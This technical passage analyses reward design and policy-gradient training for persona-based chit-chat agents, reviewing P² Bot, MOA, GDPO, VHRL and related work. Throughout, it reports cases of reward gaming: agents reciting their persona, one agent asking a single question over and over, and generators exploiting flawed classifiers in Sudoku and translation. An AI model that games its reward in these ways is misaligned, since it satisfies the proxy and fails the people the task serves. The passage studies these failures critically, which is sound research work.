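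This problem did not show up with the prompted partner, with which training raised the first assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned partner, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that partner scored 82.5. Testing a chit-chat agent with a partner it wasn't trained with would be an easy way to look for the same problem.

Like a fine-tuned user simulator, P² Bot's partner learned from human dialogues, which probably makes it more realistic than a prompted model. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model prompted to play a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8, and that a classifier could still tell the two apart after changes to the prompt. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains its simulated user on human conversations, then keeps it fixed. It uses one reward for the simulated user's output and another for the agent's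 task performance, so the agent isn't directly rewarded for what the user says. P² Bot, in contrast, uses the persona score for both speakers.

P² Bot's partner also learned from crowdworkers who were asked to get to know each other, so even a perfect imitation of them would be unusually willing to talk about its persona. Suh and colleagues add that a simulated user must stay realistic as the agent changes. People presumably seldom asked the same question three times in the conversations P² Bot's partner learned from, so its answers to an agent that repeats itself like this are a poor guide to how a person would react.

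## Combining the scores and setting the weights

An agent can game the fluency, coherence or persona score if it trains on that score alone. A composite reward should make this harder, because behaviour that raises one score often lowers another. Reciting the persona, for example, should raise the persona score but lower the coherence score. Whether recitation still pays depends on how the designer combines the scores, which is usually by a weighted sum:

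$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is one of the scores and $w_k$ is its weight.

### Training on one score at a time

Mesgar and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of their four scores and another on the weighted sum, then compared the agents on conversations held out from reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | F1 | Perplexity | Repetition | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
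| Persona only | 16.34 | 25.35 | 36.20% | 34.02% | 64.62% | 1.36% |
| Coherence only | 16.12 | 21.44 | 13.36% | 12.24% | 86.34% | 1.42% |
| Likelihood only | 12.77 | 4.76 | 12.21% | 0.46% | 99.35% | 0.20% |
| Repetition term only | 17.91 | 21.35 | 1.62% | 3.53% | 95.90% | 0.57% |
| Weighted sum | 20.75 | 12.36 | 9.61% | 14.14% | 84.54% | 1.32% |

F1 measures word overlap with the human reply. The last three columns show the labels the NLI classifier gave to pairs of a reply and a persona fact.

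The persona-only agent, which answered every message with "hunting" six times, had by far the most entailments and the most repetition. It also contradicted its persona almost seven times as often as the likelihood-only agent, even though its reward penalised contradictions and the other agent's did not. The likelihood-only agent had little to contradict because it said almost nothing about itself.

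The perplexity column is probably the fluency scorer's perplexity on the agent's replies, since training on likelihood lowered it so much. If so, the likelihood-only agent's replies were far more predictable than human utterances, on which the same scorer had a perplexity of 10.01. The weighted sum kept the agent's perplexity close to the human value. It also gave the highest F1, but less than half as many entailments as the persona score alone.

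Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on role-playing agents in *MOA*. GPT-4o, a large language model, graded each reply for basic dialogue, persona knowledge and speaking style. They then tested the agents on RoleMRC, a benchmark of role-play and instruction following. On the benchmark's knowledge measure, the agent trained only on persona knowledge scored 0.71, while the one trained only on style scored 0.46. On multi-turn instructions, training only on basic dialogue gave 0.77 and training only on style gave 0.39. An agent trained on all three grades scored 0.67 on knowledge and 0.70 on multi-turn instructions, in each case slightly below the higher single-grade score reported here.

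### Searching for good weights

Mesgar and colleagues tried 30 sets of weights and kept the one with the highest F1. The chosen weights were 0.40 for the persona score, 0.16 for coherence, 0.22 for likelihood and 0.22 for the repetition term. This set had an F1 of 20.75, compared with 18.27 for equal weights.

The results are too noisy to support such exact weights. With only the persona and likelihood scores in the sum, a persona weight of 0.60 gave an F1 of 16.98, 0.65 gave 19.90, and 0.70 gave 16.37. With four scores, weights of 0.50 for persona and 0.15 for each of the others gave 20.25, while raising the likelihood weight to 0.20 gave 17.64. F1 is unlikely to depend so sharply on a change of 0.05 in one weight, so most of these differences probably come from random variation between training runs.

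With every weight at zero, F1 was only 2.04. Training seems to have made the agent much worse, even though no reply earned any reward and the agent should have stayed roughly as it was. This may be because each update uses the difference between the reward and a second model's prediction of it, so a wrong prediction changes the agent even when the reward is zero.

Seven of the 30 sets of weights gave an F1 above 20, all with a persona weight between 0.40 and 0.50. This supports a substantial persona weight balanced by the other scores, but it can't show that a coherence weight of 0.16 is better than 0.20, which gave an F1 of 20.57 in a similar set.

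Choosing the best of 30 noisy results also tends to overstate how good the winner is. On the separate evaluation data, the chosen agent's F1 was 17.78, only 0.72 above the supervised agent's. Unlike the evaluation data, the conversations that the researchers used to choose the weights were already in the supervised agent's training data, which probably inflated F1 on those conversations.

F1 is an odd criterion for choosing the weights. It measures how closely an agent imitates human replies, and Mesgar and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning because such imitation does not make an agent consistent. Liu and colleagues tried F1 as the training reward for P² Bot and found the result "far from satisfactory". Using F1 to choose among 30 weight sets is less risky, because the agent never trains on it directly and has little opportunity to exploit it.

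Liu and colleagues set P² Bot's weights to 0.4 for fluency, 0.1 for coherence and 0.5 for persona, without explaining the choice. In their experiments, they add the scores in that order and never train on the persona score without the other two. The large gain from adding the persona score therefore doesn't show whether these weights are good or whether the agent needed the other scores.

### Three replies under P² Bot's weights

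These weights can favour a bad reply. Suppose the partner says it has been raining all day, and the agent's persona includes four children and a new cat. The scores below are invented, but the totals use P² Bot's weights. The coherence scores are the logarithms of probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Reply | Fluency | Coherence | Persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic: "Here too. My new cat refuses to go out." | −3.0 | −0.11 | 1.0 | −0.71 |
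| Generic: "Oh, that's too bad." | −1.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.57 |
| Recital: "I have four children." | −2.5 | −2.30 | 2.0 | −0.23 |

The best reply has the lowest total. It scores below the generic reply because it is less predictable and so loses 0.6 in fluency. It scores below the recital mainly because of the persona score. The classifier correctly gives the recital a very low coherence score, but at a weight of 0.1 this lowers the recital's total by only 0.22 relative to the on-topic reply.

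With the other weights unchanged, the recital has the highest total until the coherence weight reaches about 0.31. The generic reply then scores highest until the weight passes 0.34, more than three times P² Bot's weight, after which the on-topic reply does. A designer who raised the weight just enough to stop the recitals would therefore get an agent that gives the generic reply, "Oh, that's too bad."

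The recital's persona score of 2.0 may be unrealistically high, because the Receiver's training pushes most of its scores towards zero. But even with a persona score of 1.05, the recital would still beat the on-topic reply, because the recital is also more fluent.

### What a weight measures

Policy gradient compares each reply's reward with a baseline, so a score matters only if it differs between replies. Its influence is roughly its weight multiplied by its standard deviation across the replies that the agent tries, so weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 don't necessarily equal the scores' shares of influence.

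Liao and colleagues list the grades for one group of 16 replies from training. The grades for persona knowledge and style ranged from 0 to 1, but every reply got 1.0 for basic dialogue, so the dialogue grade had no effect in that group at any weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, points out that a score that varies a lot can dominate the sum even when the designer has given the others substantial weights.

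If P² Bot's classifier gives all the sampled replies probabilities between 0.90 and 0.99, the coherence score can change the total by only about 0.01. Raising the fluency score from −3.0 to −1.5 adds 0.6, about 60 times as much, although the fluency weight is only four times the coherence weight. Coherence matters much more when some replies are nonsense, since a probability of 0.0001 lowers a reply's total by 0.92.

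The fluency and coherence scores cannot rise above zero, but the persona score has no upper limit. Starting from the generic reply in the example, an agent can gain at most 0.6 from better fluency and 0.07 from better coherence. As training brings these two scores close to zero, more of any further gain has to come from the persona score, even though its weight stays the same.

Its influence also declines over the conversation, because its total discounted weight falls from 1.94 in the first turn to 1 in the last. The fluency and coherence scores, by contrast, cover only the current reply in every turn.

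Even when scores are bounded, a weight is hard to interpret without the formula for the score it multiplies. A reply that entails one of five persona facts scores about 0.20 under Mesgar and colleagues' formula and 0.98 under Song and colleagues'. With a weight of 0.40, the first score adds 0.08 to the total, as much as raising the average log-probability per token by about 1.4. The second would add 0.39, so mentioning one fact could outweigh any difference in likelihood, which contributes at most 0.22.

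### Alternatives to the raw sum

Designers can bound each score, standardise the scores, or count one score only when another passes a threshold. These methods give quite different results for the three invented replies. Every row of the table uses P² Bot's weights.

| Method | On topic | Generic | Recital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weighted sum | −0.71 | −0.57 | **−0.23** |
| Bounded scores | **0.69** | 0.40 | 0.66 |
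| Standardised scores | −0.37 | −0.02 | **0.39** |
| Persona counts only if coherence probability is at least 0.5 | −0.71 | **−0.57** | −1.23 |
| Same threshold, and fluency counts only below −3.5 | **0.49** | 0.03 | −0.23 |

**Bounding** here means putting fluency on Mesgar and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, using the coherence probability without its logarithm, and capping the persona score at 1. The on-topic reply scores higher because the cap removes the recital's advantage in persona score. Halving every persona score to fit it between 0 and 1 would instead put the recital ahead, 0.66 to 0.44. A cap removes the agent's incentive to raise a score beyond it, whereas rescaling leaves that incentive in place.

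Setting the cap still requires a judgement about how much persona is enough. With a cap of 1.1, the recital would win again, because it trails by only 0.03 on the other scores.

**Standardising** subtracts each score's mean over the sampled replies and divides by its standard deviation. All three scores then have the same spread, so the weights directly measure each score's influence. The recital still gets the highest combined score, because standardising doesn't correct badly chosen weights. If coherence should matter more than persona, weighting coherence at 0.1 and persona at 0.5 is wrong however the scores are scaled.

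### Normalising each reward separately

Recent training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training changes each reply's probability. This normalises the total reward but does not correct an imbalance among the scores that make it up.

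Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information by normalising only the total score. GDPO instead normalises each score within the group of replies, adds up the results, and then normalises again over the whole batch. Suppose a group has two replies, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first reply fails both tests and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second reply passes both. In that case, GDPO's advantages before the batch step are −1.41 and 1.41, so passing both tests has a stronger effect.

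GDPO does not recover all the lost information. In another of the researchers' examples, two replies pass only the first test and a third passes only the second. They say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, while GRPO gives zeros. With equal weights, however, GDPO's formula also gives zeros, because each reply's two normalised scores cancel out. This seems reasonable, since a designer who gives the tests equal weight has no preference among these replies.

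In five runs on a task where a small Qwen model had to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.18% with GRPO to 32.81%, and the rate of correct formatting from 76.33% to 80.66%. The score for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the score for formatting was 0 or 1, so some of the improvement may come from putting the two scores on the same scale.

Programs could check the answers in this task, and Liu, Dong and colleagues ran their other tests on mathematics and code. Normalising learned dialogue scores separately carries an extra risk, because it could amplify small errors that would barely affect a raw sum. If a coherence classifier gives every reply in a group a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, the differences may be meaningless, but separate normalisation makes them as large as real differences in the other scores.

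### Paying for one score only when another is high enough

Liu, Dong and colleagues also found a problem that normalisation did not solve. They trained models to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens, giving one score of 0 or 1 for correctness and another for keeping to the limit. The scores had the same range, but keeping to the limit was much easier than answering correctly. With both GRPO and GDPO, a small model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell at first.

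Lowering the weight of the length score did not reliably help. In a larger model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference to how often answers were too long, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers then gave credit for length only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Once credit for length depended on correctness, adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect.

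Persona training has a similar imbalance, since reciting a persona sentence is much easier than fitting it into the conversation. A designer could therefore give credit for the persona only when coherence is high enough. In the three-reply example, this moves the recital from first place to last, but the generic reply then wins on fluency. The on-topic reply wins only if the fluency score also becomes a threshold that penalises only very unlikely text (below −3.5). The fluency threshold alone would not be enough, since the recital would then beat the on-topic reply by 0.77 to 0.49.

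This method has two problems in chit-chat. Liu, Dong and colleagues could compare each answer with the known solution, but a coherence classifier can be wrong. If it accepts recitals because they match the persona in its input, the threshold will not stop them. Their formula also sets a score to zero when its condition fails. This works for a score whose lowest value is zero, but zero is the best value of P² Bot's fluency and coherence scores. Making either of them conditional in this way would give the best score to replies that fail the condition.

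### Weights that change during training

Liao and colleagues designed MOA because the grades they use for role-play often conflict. For instance, a long, structured answer may show the character's knowledge but spoil the speaking style. Under fixed weights, training can still make a reply with a poor style grade more probable because its other grades are high.

MOA adjusts the weights at every step. For each kind of grade $d$, it fits a straight line through the recent averages and predicts the next one. The difference between the actual and predicted averages, $u_d$, determines the weight:

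$$w_d = \frac{e^{\beta u_d}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the weights respond more strongly to these differences. The grade with the largest weight becomes the focus of that step. MOA then updates only on the largest set of replies that come in the same order by this grade as by the weighted total. This should remove replies with a low focus grade but a high total.

Liao and colleagues reason that a grade rising faster than its trend is currently the easiest to learn and so the most worth learning. This could be a bad rule if the agent is gaming a grade. If the agent starts reciting its persona because the judge scores that highly, the persona grade jumps above its trend and MOA gives it more weight. The extra weight should disappear once the trend catches up, but by then the habit may be well established. *GDPO*'s mathematics experiment also suggests that the easiest score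 may need less weight.

The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, their weights improve the reward faster than equal weights do. One assumption is that the gradients for different grades are orthogonal, so a small step to improve one grade leaves the others unchanged. The proof therefore does not cover the conflicts between grades that motivated the method. Some of the faster rise in reward may also come from gaming.

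The changing weights account for only a small part of MOA's results. The table gives average scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o as the judge on both benchmarks.

| Training | PersonaGym | RoleMRC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.58 | 0.57 |
| GRPO | 4.34 | 0.59 |
| With reasoning and GPT-4o examples | 4.70 | 0.71 |
| Full MOA | 4.75 | 0.75 |

In the last two rows, the agent reasons about its character before each training reply, and every group of 16 replies includes one written by GPT-4o. Changing the weights and removing conflicting replies raised the averages by only another 0.05 and 0.04. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing conflicting replies raised the RoleMRC average from 0.56 to 0.58 but lowered the knowledge measure from 0.47 to 0.44.

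Liao and colleagues include the GPT-4o replies partly to limit gaming. They warn that a judge may give a long reply a higher persona grade for redundant facts. A strong reply in the group raises the average, so a padded reply gains less by comparison. But GPT-4o wrote these replies, graded the training replies and judged the final tests, so a bias toward its own style could affect all three. When Claude graded the PersonaGym answers instead, MOA and GPT-4o tied at 4.66. This makes it less likely that MOA's high score depended on having GPT-4o as the judge, but the researchers did not use Claude to check the gain from changing the weights.

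### Normalising by character

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, also worry that learned reward models may invite reward hacking, so they use scores that a program can compute from reference data. Before replying, their agent names the aspects of the character that matter in the conversation, such as knowledge or emotion, and describes them. One score checks whether the named aspects match the reference labels (weight 0.4), another compares the descriptions with reference text (0.2), and the third measures word overlap between the reply and a reference reply (0.2).

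This doesn't rule out gaming, because an agent can reuse likely words without saying anything sensible. The overlap score is also close to the F1 reward that Liu and colleagues found disappointing. In Character-R1, the overlap score levelled off at a fairly low value during training. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was finding better replies than the reference, but it may also have been unable to match the reference more closely.

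They sort the characters into seven groups by profile similarity. For each group, they keep a running mean and variance of every score, and use these to standardise the scores before adding them up. They say this is meant to stop certain characters or types of reward from dominating training.

However, GRPO already does much of this normalization. It compares replies to the same prompt, so they all play the same character. Subtracting a mean for that character shifts all their totals equally, and this shift cancels when GRPO subtracts their average. A change in the overall scale cancels when GRPO divides by their standard deviation. The only remaining effect is on the balance among the three scores, which can now differ from one group of characters to another.

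The benefit was small and uneven. On CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark, the average score was 3.832 with this normalisation and 3.804 without it. Normalisation improved eight of the 13 measures, including memory and factual accuracy, but worsened the other five. The largest change was a fall from 4.875 to 4.544 in how consistently the agent kept to the attributes of an assigned bot character.

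## Training the agent by policy gradient in self-play

Mesgar and colleagues have their agent write one reply to a recorded dialogue from PERSONA-CHAT, which a program then scores. People wrote all the dialogue the agent responds to, but nobody answers its reply, so the reward can't take later turns into account. P² Bot's persona reward depends on those turns, so Liu and colleagues simulate them in self-play.

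### How P² Bot's self-play works

Both speakers start as copies of one model, which has already had two passes of supervised training. One copy is the agent, and the other plays the user with its parameters frozen. If both copies learned, they could drift together towards exchanges that score well but no longer resemble human chat.

Each simulated dialogue has five steps:

1. The researchers pair two speakers at random, each with a persona.
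2. The user opens with an utterance from PERSONA-CHAT, because the model has difficulty writing a good one without any dialogue history.
3. The agent samples its reply one token at a time, until it produces an end token or reaches the maximum length.
4. The two copies alternate until each has spoken three times.
5. Once the dialogue is complete, a program scores the agent's three replies, and the training algorithm updates the agent's parameters.

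The agent samples its replies to get more variety than beam search would give. The paper's notation suggests that the user gives its top-ranked reply each time. If so, the user always gives the same reply to the same history, and an agent that finds a question with a high-scoring answer can rely on getting that answer again.

The whole phase used 2,000 dialogues, or 6,000 agent replies, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

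### From expected reward to an update

In a given state $s$, the agent's expected reward is the average over all possible replies, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a)$$

Training should change the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases $J$, which is its gradient. No program can compute this sum, since there are far too many possible replies. But the derivative of a logarithm gives the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting it turns the gradient into another average:

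$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla p_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(a)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

The REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, estimates this average by sampling replies from the agent's own policy. It scores each reply and moves the parameters along $\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid s)$, the direction that makes the reply more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. Because the algorithm never differentiates the reward, any program that outputs a number can serve as the scorer.

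REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. P² Bot's fluency and coherence scores are never above zero, so a reply's total reward is often negative. REINFORCE would then make the reply less probable, even if it was the best one available. Worse replies would eventually lose more probability than better ones, but only after many samples.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward reduces the noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled reply, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

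$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid s) \right] = b\, \nabla \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The difference $R(a) - b$ is the reply's advantage. Liu and colleagues use the mean reward of the mini-batch, the small set of replies used for one update, as the baseline. This choice is common, but it doesn't reduce noise the most. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the constant baseline that does, an average reward that weights each reply by the squared size of its gradient, so replies that would move the parameters furthest count most.

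### One update with three replies

If a mini-batch consists of the three invented replies to the partner who says it has been raining all day, each sampled once, their mean reward under P² Bot's weights is −0.50.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic: "Here too. My new cat refuses to go out." | −0.71 | −0.21 | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Generic: "Oh, that's too bad." | −0.57 | −0.07 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
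| Recital: "I have four children." | −0.23 | +0.27 | 20.0% | 27.7% |

The last column assumes a toy policy with only these three replies and one adjustable number for each. With a step size of 1, the update multiplies each probability by $e^{\text{advantage}}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A real update is much smaller and also affects other replies, since all replies share the same parameters. The direction is still the same, so a correct update makes the agent recite more if the reward ranks the recital first.

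### Comparing early turns with late ones

In P² Bot's mini-batches, unlike in this example, the agent samples only one reply in each state, so the baseline comes from replies in other states. A reply can get a positive advantage just because its state tends to produce high rewards.

The discounted persona reward probably makes this worse. The reward for a first-turn reply also includes credit for four later utterances, while the reward for a third-turn reply includes none. Suppose every utterance by either speaker has a persona score of 1, and the other scores are equal. At P² Bot's persona weight of 0.5, the agent's replies receive 0.97 in the first turn, 0.88 in the second and 0.50 in the third. If the mini-batch contains equal numbers of replies from each turn, the baseline is 0.78. The advantages are then +0.19, +0.09 and −0.28, although the replies are equally good.

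The paper does not state whether mini-batches mix turns, so this effect is an inference from the formulas. It would not bias training on average, because an extra 0.19 for every possible first-turn reply cancels out for the same reason that a baseline does. But the cancellation needs many samples, and in 2,000 dialogues the agent has few chances to try different replies in similar states. Until the effect cancels out, whatever the agent says in the first turn tends to become more probable, and whatever it says in the third tends to become less so. A separate baseline for each turn would remove the problem with almost no extra computation.

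### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues measured each stage on rephrased personas, comparing the agent's replies with human ones:

| Training | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 18.14 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning on fluency | 18.32 | 0.60 |
| Fluency and coherence | 18.41 | 0.61 |
| Fluency, coherence and persona | 19.08 | 0.75 |

BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, so even the best agent shares very few four-word phrases with the human replies. The final gain is only 0.14 points, although that is a 23% relative increase. F1 is more informative, and its rise of 0.94 over the supervised model is far larger than the variation between runs.

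This result is still modest next to the headline claim of a 13.4% improvement in F1 over the strongest baseline, Lost in Conversation, which scored 16.83. The supervised model was already 1.31 points ahead of that baseline, so reinforcement learning contributed less than half of the 2.25-point lead. The comparison also leaves out TransferTransfo, for which the paper has no result on rephrased personas. On the original personas, P² Bot beat TransferTransfo by only 19.77 to 19.09.

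Both measures judge one reply at a time in recorded dialogues, so they can't detect problems that appear when the agent talks for longer. After enough rounds of training, the self-play dialogues sometimes fell into repeated cycles, as they had for Li and colleagues in 2016. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their procedure could encourage cycles because the reward has no term for repetition between turns, the user's answers are predictable, and each update makes replies that have already scored well more likely.

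Self-play may also explain why F1 itself made such a poor reward. Only the first utterance of each simulated dialogue comes from the dataset. By the second turn, the conversation has usually diverged from the recorded one, so the recorded human reply answers something the simulated user never said. Rewarding the agent for matching that reply would be close to rewarding it for using common words. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers set up this trial, so other explanations are possible.

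### One number for every token

A reply gets a single reward, but the agent chose it token by token. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the REINFORCE update for one reply is

$$(R(a) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \nabla \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, s)$$

Every token in a reply has the same multiplier. When the agent trained by Mesgar and colleagues answers a message about cooking with "i love to cook , i have 2 dogs .", the first clause fits the conversation and the second earns the persona score. A high total reward makes both clauses more probable, and a low total makes both less probable. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Training can separate the contributions of the two clauses only by sampling many replies, some that mention the dogs and some that don't.

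Future rewards add to the problem. If P² Bot says "I love skiing. What are your hobbies?" and the user names a hobby, the tokens about skiing get as much credit for that answer as the tokens in the question.

### A critic for each token

Mesgar and colleagues replace the shared baseline with a critic, a small model that learns to predict the final reward while the reply is still incomplete. For position $k$, the critic multiplies the agent's internal vector $h_k$ by a learned vector $w$. The update becomes

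$$\sum_k \left( R - w^{\top} h_k \right) \nabla \log p_\theta(a_k \mid a_{<k}, s)$$

The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the actual reward, with five updates for every update of the agent.

Unlike a mini-batch mean, this baseline adapts to the state. If a persona is easy to mention in some conversation, the critic can predict a high reward from the start, so an ordinary reply gets no undeserved credit. The baseline also changes within a reply. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 throughout "i love to cook", then 0.4 once the reply has mentioned the dogs, and the final reward is 0.4. The early tokens each get an advantage of 0.2. The tokens after the mention, including the full stop, get zero because the critic already predicted the final reward. But "cook" still gets credit for the later mention of the dogs, and only other samples, in which the reply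 continues badly, can correct that.

The published formula is flawed because the critic's prediction for position $k$ depends on the tokens up to and including $k$, and a baseline must not depend on the choice being evaluated. A perfect critic's prediction would already include the effect of token $k$, so the advantage would average zero for every token and the agent would learn nothing. The method works as intended if $h_k$ is the vector from which the model predicts token $k$, computed before that token is generated. The researchers may well have implemented it this way.

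With all other settings equal, their agent's reward rose faster and fluctuated less with the critic than with REINFORCE. However, they compared only the reward curves, which don't show whether the replies differed in quality. A critic helps the agent raise the proxy reward, including by gaming it.

### Rewarding the plan instead of the words

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried a different approach to credit assignment, in which the agent learns from one decision per utterance as well as from each word choice. A word-level agent chooses among 20,000 words at every step, and a reward that spans several turns has to be divided among those choices.

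Their model, VHRED, has a suitable place for such a decision. One recurrent network reads each utterance word by word, and a second updates once per utterance to track the conversation. Before replying, the model draws a random vector $z$ from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the conversation so far. A third network turns $z$ into words, so the vector works roughly as a plan for the whole reply.

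Their training method, VHRL, treats both the draw of $z$ and the choice of words as actions. It minimises

$$-\left[ \alpha R \log p_\theta(z \mid s) + \beta R \log p_\theta(a \mid z, s) \right]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the reward at each level. If a question earns a high reward, the first term makes similar plans more probable without having to work through each word.

The model learned from 109,000 Reddit conversations and then talked to a fixed copy of itself. It had no persona, and its composite reward had five scores:

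- *Sentiment* (weight 0.15) favours replies that a classifier associates with positive emojis.
- *Question* (0.25) gives credit when a reply contains a question word and a question mark.
- *Repetition* (0.5) penalises words that the agent has used in earlier turns, apart from question words and very common words.
- *Similarity* (0.05) is the cosine similarity between the agent's utterance and the user's.
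- *Toxicity* (0.05) penalises a reply by the probability that a classifier gives to its being toxic.

Saleh and colleagues standardised each score before weighting it. They then had 100 crowdworkers chat live with the agents for at least three turns each. This is a stronger test than rating simulated dialogues, because people could type whatever they liked. Each total in the table is the sum of four ratings from 1 to 7, for quality, fluency, diversity and how much the replies depended on what the person said. These totals are calculated from the individual ratings, because the paper's printed totals for the single-score agents do not match those ratings.

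| Reward | Word-level REINFORCE | VHRL |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| Sentiment only | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity only | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Repetition only | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Question only | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| All five | 13.8 | 14.5 |

VHRED without any reinforcement learning scored 14.3 in the same study as the agents trained on all five scores. VHRL scored higher when trained on repetition alone, and highest of all when trained on the question score alone. But the single-score agents were tested in a separate study, so their scores are only loosely comparable with the others.

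The worst result in the table came from a word-level agent that gamed the question reward. It quickly learned to ask one question over and over. It beat VHRL on the proxy, but its diversity rating fell to 2.45, compared with 4.47 for VHRL. People's chats with it were the longest in either study, at 12.98 on average. Saleh and colleagues treat chat length as a sign of engagement, but this agent had the lowest quality rating in its study.

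The similarity reward failed in a less obvious way, because better control over the reply helps only if the reward measures something worthwhile. VHRL raised similarity more than word-level training did, but people rated its replies as less dependent on what they had said, 2.22 against 2.73.

The researchers argue that a combination of partly conflicting scores is harder to exploit. The word-level agent's results support this, since its quality rating was 2.89 with all five scores and 2.39 with the question score alone. But VHRL, which kept its variety under the question score, was rated lower for quality with all five scores (2.91) than with the question score alone (3.27). The combined reward also has a gap, because the repetition penalty ignores almost every word in a question such as "What do you do?", so an agent can repeat it with little penalty. With all five scores, the word-level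 agent's diversity rating was only 3.67, compared with 4.43 for the untrained model. VHRL kept most of that diversity, at 4.26, but its total was just 0.2 above the untrained model's, out of a possible 28, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

VHRED used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test utterances, and reinforcement learning cut that rate by more than two thirds. In a published example, though, the agent trained to avoid toxic language responds to an insult by talking about how much time it spends in its sunroom.

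Saleh and colleagues limited self-play to three turns per speaker after an opening sentence, because longer simulated conversations were more likely to degenerate and go off topic. P² Bot's dialogues are about as short. Longer dialogues would let a reward cover more of the conversation, but the agent would train on contexts that no person would create.

### What PPO and GRPO change

PPO and GRPO, the usual methods in recent work, keep the same basic gradient. PPO limits each update by computing, for every token, the ratio $\rho$ of the token's present probability to its probability when the agent sampled it. It then maximises

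$$\min\left( \rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A \right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, usually computed with a critic, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 gives no further incentive once its probability reaches 0.12. This makes it safe to take several steps on the same replies, whereas REINFORCE normally discards them after one. But the limit starts afresh with each new batch. Ten batches that each raise a probability by 20% multiply it by about six, so clipping slows gaming without preventing it.

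GRPO needs no critic because its baseline is the mean reward of a group of replies to the same prompt. An easy persona or an early turn raises the whole group's rewards, so it gives no single reply an advantage. This would solve P² Bot's problem with mixed turns, but GRPO would still reinforce the recital. When it standardises the rewards of the three replies about the rain, the recital gets an advantage of 1.11 and the on-topic reply gets −0.84.

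The method is harder to apply to whole conversations, because dialogues that start from the same prompt diverge after the first reply, and by the second turn the agent is answering a different message in each. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), one model plays all the participants in a single shared conversation, each with its own persona prompt, and those participants form the group. They receive rewards only when the conversation ends, for outcomes such as winning or completing a task. This suits games and negotiations, where the outcome is clear. In chit-chat, the final reward would have to come from another learned score, and that one number would have to be spread over every token of every turn.

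## Finding out whether the agent is gaming its reward

The reward rises during training whether the agent is improving or gaming the scores, so developers can't use the reward curve to distinguish the two. Testing the scorers before training isn't enough either, because a scorer that is accurate on its test data can fail on the text the agent produces later.

### Why an accurate scorer is not enough

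*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates reward gaming with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A text generator received the first part of a valid grid and had to complete it. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. The researchers trained the classifier on a million grids. The only ones ending in 7 were 500 invalid grids that they had deliberately labelled valid.

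The classifier labelled 99.3% of the test grids correctly, but it also accepted 1,000 out of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. Its average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. For a generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% were valid.

Gaming can also arise when the labels are correct but a harmless feature happens to correlate with good text. Pang and colleagues trained a translation system on a score that predicted, word by word, whether an expert would mark an error. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, and during training the share of translations containing one rose above three-quarters. BLEU was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 during it. In another run, the system inserted the word "conduct"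 where it made no sense. The researchers suspect that banning such words would only lead the system to others that are harder to notice.

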